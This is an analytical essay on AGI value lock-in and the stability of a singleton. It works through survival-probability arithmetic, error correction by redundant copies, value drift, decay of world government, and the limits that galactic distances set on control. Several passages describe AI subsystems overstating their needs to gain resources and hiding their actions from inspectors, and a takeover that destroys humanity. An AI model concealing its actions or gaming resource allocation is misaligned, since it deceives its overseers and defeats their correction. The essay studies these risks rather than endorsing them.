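In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to record a detailed set of values and build an institution that pursued them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would keep exact copies of its values in many places and correct any errors in them. Loyal AI systems would do the work that human officials and soldiers do now. They assume that developers can make AI pursue the goals they choose, and that the institution is strong enough to defeat any opponent. They conclude that this kind of lock-in is possible, but do not claim that it will happen.

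If an institution has the same risk q of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − q)^t. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, q must be 1 − 0.5^(1/1,000,000), or about 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Time with an even chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 37% | 690 years |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,900 years |
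| 7 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 million years |

An annual risk of 7 in 10 million means one fatal event every 1.4 million years on average. The largest volcanic eruptions happen more often than that, so an institution this durable would have to survive several of them. It would also have to survive every war, accident and political crisis with nearly the same reliability.

A very long reign is worth taking seriously even if we aren't confident that the yearly risk of its ending is very low. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The average is about 0.5%, and an institution with that risk would almost certainly end within a few thousand years. But if the lower risk is the true one, the institution has a 90% chance of lasting a million years, which makes the overall chance about 45%. The estimate therefore depends on how plausible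 the very low risk is, and no human institution has lasted long enough to help us judge that.

Copying errors are the easiest threat to deal with. Suppose a computer stores a goal as a string of ones and zeros, and each digit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the computer keeps three independent copies, it can compare them and use the value that at least two share for each digit. This fails only if at least two copies have the same digit wrong. The chance of that is one in a trillion for any given pair, and there are three possible pairs, so the error rate per digit falls to about three in a trillion.

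Even that rate is too high for a large file. A model with a trillion weights of 16 digits each has 16 trillion digits.

| Independent copies | Wrong digits expected in the whole file after one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million |
| 3 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.00016 |
| 7 | 0.0000000006 |

With seven copies and a check every year, the chance of even one wrong digit in a million years is about 1 in 1,800. A biological population can't preserve its genes so exactly.

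The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A single event, such as a flaw in the checking program, could corrupt all of them in the same way. If the chance of that is one in a billion, it is more than 300 times the error rate with three copies, and adding more copies does not reduce it. The systems that use the files can also share a flaw, as in Lo and Zhao's lineages.

Engineers reduce shared failures by using different designs. NASA's Space Shuttle had four computers running the same flight software and a fifth running a program written by another company, in case a mistake in the first program disabled all four. A dominant machine intelligence could likewise have several differently built systems check one another. But programmers working separately often make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem, and systems with different designs may interpret their shared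 goal differently.

### The same goal in a different world

Storing a goal exactly doesn't ensure that it will be applied the same way over time. The US Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that states could still execute people for crimes they had committed at 16 or 17. By 2005 the judges and the society around them had changed, and the court ruled that the same words prohibited these executions.

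Forethought suggests that a government could keep a copy of the original AGI it had trained on its constitution, and reload this copy to check whether later systems still followed their original goals. Human courts have no equivalent. Americans would need to be able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant and treat the answers as final.

Starting every ruling from the original AGI would stop mistakes from building on one another. Suppose each major ruling has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misreading the goal. After a thousand rulings, there is a 63% chance of at least one serious mistake. If each ruling starts from the previous one, later rulings would inherit that mistake. Returning to the original AGI each time may not reduce the number of mistakes, but the next ruling need not repeat them.

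However, the original AGI would know nothing about what had happened since its creation. Suppose its goal was to protect human beings, and 50,000 years later some of their descendants live as software while others have changed their genes so much that they can't have children with the rest. To decide who counts as human, the AGI would need a long briefing. Whoever prepared the briefing could influence the decision, and so could the order in which the AGI learned the facts. If it learned enough to understand the new world fully, it might no longer judge as it originally did.

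The problem is worse if nobody wrote the goal down and the model only picked it up in training. Saving the model's weights preserves how it responds to any input, but not what its developers intended in situations they never tested. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases one of Yudkowsky and Soares's main arguments as the claim that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. Hanson thinks this reasoning would count against almost any large change in minds. The argument is still a problem for anyone who hopes to lock in particular values, because even a faithfully preserved AGI could surprise the people who built it.

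### Cancer in a body, and in a government

A dominant machine intelligence that governed a planet would probably need many AI systems to run its factories, power stations and research. These systems would share a government, but some could still gain at the expense of others. For example, a system that overstated its needs might receive more computing power and then use it to defend its budget.

The human body faces the same problem. Nearly all of its tens of trillions of cells descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. When a mutation makes a cell divide faster than it should, that cell's descendants spread, even though they may kill the body they depend on. Common ancestry and a common interest in survival are therefore not enough to prevent competition.

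Bodies use several defences against cancer. Cells repair damaged DNA, and many destroy themselves if the damage is too great. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times. The immune system kills some abnormal cells. These defences can work even in very large bodies. Elephants have about a hundred times as many cells as people but don't get cancer more often, probably in part because they have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene that occurs only once in the human genome.

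A singleton would have some advantages over a body. It could compare each of its systems with a master copy, and it could encrypt their code so that, as Bostrom suggests, almost any random change would stop a system from working. But neither precaution prevents changes that come from learning, and a singleton that forbade all learning could not adapt to anything new. Elephants' defences against cancer evolved through trial and error, as animals with weaker defences died young and left fewer offspring. A singleton would have to design its defences without that process, because there would be only one of it. It would also need them to work for as long as it lasted, whereas most bodies need to control cancer only long enough to raise their young.

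Over very long periods, even a slight internal advantage matters. If one type of subsystem started with a trillionth of the singleton's resources and its holdings grew 1% a year faster than the rest, it would control half of the total in less than 2,800 years. Inspectors could prevent this by removing about 1% of its holdings each year, as long as they recognised the type. The subsystems that best concealed what they were doing would therefore be the most likely to spread, as with AI agents that hide their corner-cutting from developers.

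### Whether a world government would decay

Hanson expects problems even if no part of the government is disloyal. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares global governance to systems that become harder to change as they age. When programmers add features to a large piece of software, separate parts come to depend on one another, and later changes become harder. Owners eventually discard most such software and start again. Laws also become more complicated, and older firms grow more slowly, although they don't seem to fail more often than young ones.

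Competitive industries and the living world as a whole keep improving, partly because new firms and species replace those that fail. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like an industry or a single ageing firm. With no outside competitors, its officials could focus on internal disputes, suppress dissent and make themselves harder to remove. It would also be a single point of failure for the whole world.

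Hanson later added a note about a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The rise supports Hanson's comparison, but the levelling off suggests that decay doesn't always continue. These states also had neighbours who could conquer them when they became weak.

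The earlier estimate, an even chance of lasting a million years, assumed a constant risk. If a singleton did decay continuously, its risk would rise over time and it would last far less long. For example, if the yearly risk started at 7 in 10 million and doubled every 10,000 years, the singleton would have an even chance of lasting about 61,000 years.

An AI government might be better than people at starting again. Emperor Justinian had lawyers reorganise and simplify Roman law in the sixth century, and a machine could rewrite its whole system much more often. But it could lose or misread its goals in each rewrite, and there would be no independent government to compare the result with. Hanson leaves open whether a very simple government, divided into parts that depended little on one another, could avoid decay. Even if it decayed, a singleton might stay in power because nobody else could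 replace it.

### Distance and unexpected rivals

A government confined to the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could reach it. Bostrom allows that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. This exception would not cover the colonies of a singleton that spread through our galaxy, because they could still affect one another, though very slowly.

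The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross it and a reply takes just as long. Computers on opposite sides could exchange a question and an answer only five times in a million years. At this pace, they could preserve a fixed text by comparing copies, but they could not agree on how to apply it to something new.

Central enforcement would be just as slow. Suppose a colony 1,000 light-years from the capital rebels. The news takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 2,000, so the rebels have 3,000 years to prepare. The singleton would therefore have to give each region its own forces and its own complete copy of the goals. Each region would then have the means to become independent.

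Bostrom defines an agency broadly enough to include many cultures that have come to share the same values, so a galaxy of loyal regions could still count as a singleton. But I think the term is then less informative. If the regions need at least thousands of years to settle a disagreement, they act as one agency only while they agree.

A singleton could avoid this problem by not expanding. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he has long worried that a world government might prevent the colonisation of space. Staying in the solar system would keep signal delays to hours, but one local catastrophe could destroy everything. Staying would also leave the rest of the galaxy to any other civilisation. Nobody has found evidence of one, but a rival that had been growing for millions of years could be much stronger by the time it arrived.

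Unexpected rivals could also come from inside, through a discovery that made a powerful weapon cheap or exposed a flaw in the singleton's security. Keeping seven independent copies gives little protection against such rivals, because an intelligent attacker looks for a flaw that all seven share, whereas random damage rarely affects them all in the same way. A singleton might respond by controlling all research, which would make it safer from new weapons but less able to repair its own weaknesses.

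### Whether people would survive under it

LessWrong's *Singleton* points out that a singleton doesn't have to support a civilisation and may destroy one when it comes to power. A singleton that killed everyone in its first year and then ruled for a million more would be extremely stable, so evidence about how long a singleton would last doesn't show whether people would survive.

A single dominant machine intelligence would have no rivals competing for people's support, and if it could repair its own machines, it would not need people's work either. Human survival would then depend almost entirely on its goals.

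The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a dominant machine intelligence that used the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet and its people alone. Even a slight concern for people might then be enough to save them. But a system with no such concern would have no reason to give up even that small amount. It would also start out on Earth, and it might do most of its damage before it could use the rest of the Sun's light, while the planet was still its main source of materials.

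A singleton could also preserve humanity in ways that few people would choose. It might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or store human DNA and recreate people only to study them. Stored DNA is not a living population, so it would not count as coexistence. The reserve would count if its population could recover from a disease or accident, even though the people there would have no more control over how they lived than animals in a zoo.

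Stability helps people only if the singleton's goals protect them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that otherwise it kills everyone at the start. Suppose also that it has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, and that half of collapses kill everyone, because people rely on its farms and power stations, while the other half leave people safe. Their chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.6 × (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5), or about 41%. Making the singleton perfectly stable would raise this to 60%, and only a better chance that its goals protect people could raise it further.

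Stability also makes lesser mistakes harder to correct. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord's term "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which people survive under a regime they can never escape. Hanson came to a similar worry in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He had expected a world government to fail through decay or bad decisions, but later admitted he had missed the most worrying case, a competent government with bad values.

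A singleton could limit this danger by locking in fewer rules. It could permanently forbid killing people and seizing power, for example, and let its inhabitants vote on everything else. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, so that a failure in one would not ruin them all. People could then compare different ways of living and move between them. They would still depend on the singleton to count their descendants as people and to obey votes that went against it.
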